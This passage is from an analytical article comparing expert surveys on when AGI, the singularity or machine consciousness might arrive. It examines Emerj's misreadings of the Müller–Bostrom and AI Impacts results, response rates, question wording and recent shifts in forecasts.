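Popular Mechanics based a story on the same compilation. A copy posted by intuitivefred888 (2025) has the story's earlier title, *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest*. By October, the title on the magazine's own page had "3 Months" instead of "6 Months", and it was unchanged in January 2026. The countdown came from a prediction for 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, not from any survey of scientists. Another copy, on mediastreet.ie, quotes AIMultiple's statement that scientists had been predicting AGI "around 2060" a few years before large language models advanced. Emerj's survey is one of several that could be the source of that date.

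The Latvian news site bb.lv picked up the Daily Mail's version through the outlet Focus. Its article *Humans Will No Longer Be the Most Intelligent Beings on Earth* (2025) describes the 8,590 predictions as surveys of "8,590 AI experts", but AIMultiple's own figures divide the total into 5,288 survey participants, 12 well-known individuals and 3,290 forecasts from Metaculus, a website where members of the public can make predictions.

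## How the answers compare with other surveys

Emerj compared its singularity dates with those in two academic surveys and, based on a misreading, concluded that its respondents expected an earlier date than respondents to the older survey did.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

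Emerj first reports these figures correctly, but a few paragraphs later it writes that half of the respondents saw a 90% likelihood of AGI arriving after 2075, which reverses what they said. Someone who answered 2075 was 90% sure that HLMI would exist by then, and saw a 10% chance that it would come later or never.

The mean year of 2081 that Emerj also gives is the mean of the 50% answers. The mean of the 90% answers was 2183. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the means far beyond the medians.

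The 50% date for HLMI, 2040, is the nearest figure to a best guess. It falls within 2036–2060, the most popular bracket in Emerj's survey, but Emerj had asked about the singularity rather than HLMI. Müller and Bostrom also asked how long after HLMI it would take machines to greatly surpass every human in most professions, and the median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Emerj interpreted this as predicting a singularity several decades later than its own respondents expected.

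A rough calculation suggests that the two surveys look much closer than Emerj thought. The other survey's medians give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance that superintelligence follows within 30 years, which together imply about a 38% chance of superintelligence by 2070. HLMI arriving between 2040 and 2070 adds roughly another 14 percentage points, assuming that the chances rise steadily between the published points, so the total passes 50% at around 2070. The median answer in Emerj's survey, counting "likely never", falls in 2061–2100, perhaps in the early 2070s. The calculation combines medians from separate questions, which is not strictly valid.

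### Who answered Müller and Bostrom

Emerj refers to 550 participants, but Müller and Bostrom invited about that many people and only 170 (31%) replied. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford and 10% among members of the Greek association for AI. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and its median 50% date was 2040. The medians for the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050, so the overall date of 2040 depends a good deal on the AGI group's high response rate.

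Müller and Bostrom raised the concern that many people who would have answered "never" didn't respond to their survey. Emerj reports this as a finding, but Müller and Bostrom tried to check it and found no support for it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 other non-respondents at random and pressed them by email, and three replied. Two of the three expected HLMI earlier than was typical for their group, and the third gave a mixed picture. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three answers can't settle the matter.

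Their respondents could also tick "never" separately for each probability. About 4% did so for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date, which shows that the share depended on how much confidence was required. Emerj's respondents could tick only one answer, so its 21% for "likely never" cannot be matched to either figure.

### Is HLMI the singularity?

The other survey in Emerj's comparison was Katja Grace and her team's 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace's team also used the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. Emerj treated this as a forecast of the singularity, because machines would outperform humans at everything.

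Emerj had a point, since machines that are better than humans at every task would have surpassed human intelligence in any ordinary sense. But its definition of the singularity also includes profound consequences for society, while HLMI concerns only what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them. Grace's team also asked how likely AI was to become *vastly* better than humans within two years of HLMI, and the median answer was 10%. They evidently saw HLMI as a stage that might be followed by a much larger advance. Emerj noticed the difficulty and treated HLMI as AGI for that one question.

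Emerj placed 2061 at the tail end of its 2036–2060 bracket, although 2061 is the first year of the next bracket. It also put two futurists, Ray Kurzweil and Louis Rosenberg, roughly in the 2036–2060 bracket. Kurzweil's date of 2045 fits, but Rosenberg thought AI might exceed human abilities as early as 2030, which falls in the previous bracket.

### The surveys side by side

Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023, keeping almost all the questions the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results of the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, in a 2025 journal paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

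Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, ran a much shorter poll in 2016. He asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they expected superintelligence, which he defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The options were in the next 10 years, in the next 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, and never.

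The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | What they forecast | Form of answer | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | machines do most jobs as well as a typical person | years for 10%, 50% and 90% | 2040 |
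| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | machines do every task better and more cheaply | years or probabilities, combined into one curve | 2061 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | 41% | superintelligence | one of four options | none; 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", 25% "never" |
| Emerj, about 2017–19 | 32 | unknown | the singularity | one bracket | none; middle answer in 2061–2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | as in 2016 | as in 2016 | 2060 |
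| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | as in 2016 | as in 2016 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | standing panel | does not apply | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | chance before 2100, then a year | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Etzioni's poll is the closest to Emerj's in subject and format. The shares answering "never" are similar, at 25% and 21%, but the early answers differ more. Only 7.5% of the fellows (six of 80) expected superintelligence within 25 years (by 2041), while six of Emerj's 29 usable answers were for 2035 or earlier. Bostrom's definition is more demanding than Emerj's, and small counts like these can vary by chance, but the difference is what one would expect if Emerj's contacts leaned towards early dates.

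The 2050 date in the last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's experts gave this a median probability of 80%. Their forecast therefore reaches an overall 50% chance in the late 2050s, between 2050 and the conditional 75% date of 2065.

The AI Impacts dates also measure something different from Emerj's percentages. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, combine the curves, and take the year when the combined curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement, so the resulting year depends partly on the analysts' choices.

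Emerj's 45%, by contrast, is the share of respondents who expected the singularity before 2060. If every researcher thought there was a 40% chance of a singularity by 2060, the average probability would be 40%, but nobody would pick "before 2060" over "later or never".

### How wording moves a date

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2116, compared with 2047 for machines beating humans at every possible task.

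The two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The organizers assigned the question variants at random, so different kinds of respondents can't explain the gap. Perhaps people agree to "every task" more readily because it is abstract, while "all occupations" makes them think of particular workers, such as surgeons and plumbers.

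The effect would be just as large in Emerj's brackets, where 2047 falls in 2036–2060 and 2116 falls two brackets later, in 2101–2200. Emerj's respondents had to decide for themselves what it would mean for computer intelligence to surpass human intelligence, so those who thought of tasks could have answered two brackets away from those who thought of jobs.

Even specialists mix up these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 69-year gap but uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which only requires a machine to match a typical person in most professions. Müller and Bostrom coined the term partly to avoid "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", because they feared those terms would link the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. Emerj used "singularity", and some of its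 respondents reacted to the word as well as the idea.

### Do large surveys have the same faults?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys in general may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. By contrast, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarmism. That survey put the median chance of AI causing human extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

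Grace answered such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team wrote to about 20,000 authors, every one it could reach from six leading publication venues, and paid those who took part. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so people worried about extinction had little extra reason to respond. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit partway through. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

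These are good checks, but most of them support the extinction figure, and only one bears on the dates. People with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier. A more representative sample would probably have given a date somewhat before 2047. The 85% who did not reply could still differ in ways that nobody measured. TechEmergence and Emerj ran no comparable checks, and with about 30 respondents there would have been little to compare.

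Two newer surveys show how much the results can depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and says that such views are fairly common in the AI safety community. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to staff at Anthropic and to American adults. They found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Anthropic's staff know more about the technology than most people do, but they have also chosen to work at a company built on the expectation that it will matter enormously, and a survey can't separate the effects of the two on their answers.

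### Larger surveys on consciousness

The survey by Dreksler and colleagues is the closest match to the 2015 consciousness poll. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers, 6.2% of those who received the invitation. The email did not reveal that the survey was about consciousness. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person view of the world, with perceptions, such as sights and sounds, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain. A machine could meet that definition without reflecting on itself, so it requires less than the "self-aware consciousness" in TechEmergence's question.

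Respondents who were asked to name years gave medians of 2050 for a 50% chance and 2100 for a 90% chance. The 2050 median agrees with the most popular date bracket in the 2015 poll, but if that poll's respondents were giving dates for 90% confidence, they were much more optimistic than the respondents who named years.

Other respondents gave a probability for each of several years. Their medians were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, compared with 90% by 2100 in the format that asked for years. Dreksler and colleagues note that people who had to supply years could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early.

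Researchers in this survey separately estimated the chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience. The median estimate was 10%, but the mean was 29%, so a minority must have been far more doubtful. The 2015 poll let respondents tick only one answer, so it would have recorded most of the researchers in this survey as simply giving a date.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked AI researchers whether various human-level abilities, such as working as a therapist or a judge, required subjective experience. Most did not think that any of them did, which is closer to Bengio's view that consciousness is optional than to Voss's view that it comes with intelligence. Most researchers would therefore not treat a date for AGI as a date for consciousness. The median answer was a 60% chance that anyone could tell if a machine was conscious, which is slightly more hopeful than Sharkey or Yampolskiy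 had been in 2015.

Consciousness researchers are also open to the idea. Jolien Francken and colleagues surveyed 166 of them around two scientific meetings in 2018 and 2019, and a majority thought machines could be conscious. They didn't ask when this would happen. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad did, in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Their 67 specialists gave a median 20% chance of computers with subjective experience by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Many of these specialists worked on digital minds, so they presumably already took the prospect seriously.

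### How the dates have moved

The AI Impacts surveys give the best evidence of a change in opinion because they kept asking nearly the same question. The 50% date hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but in the next survey it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. The team also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, but the resulting difference between the groups is unlikely to explain a shift of this size.

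The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 comes from a different group answering a different question, so it doesn't show that experts have since become more cautious. The institute's panel has moved the other way. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

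Forecasters who follow the technology closely have shifted their forecasts further. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

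Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier paper in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three well-known AI benchmarks. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. He found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

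This makes the six people who gave Emerj dates between 2021 and 2035 look less eccentric than they would have next to the 2016 survey's estimate of 2061. But it doesn't mean that every date should be decades earlier. Mathematics has clear right and wrong answers, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

"Before 2021", an option in the consciousness poll, is the only date range that has passed. Few AI researchers would say that machines became conscious by then. In a 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance that any AI system had subjective experience at 1%. The survey measured opinion and did not test for consciousness, so Thaler, who thought in 2015 that conscious machines already existed, could still disagree.

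The earliest FutureScape bracket runs from 2021 to the end of 2035. It may be hard to decide whether the people who chose it were right, because Emerj specified only that computer intelligence would surpass human intelligence. Todd argues that it may already have done so in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute was more specific about which workers an AI has to outperform, on what share of their tasks and at what cost.
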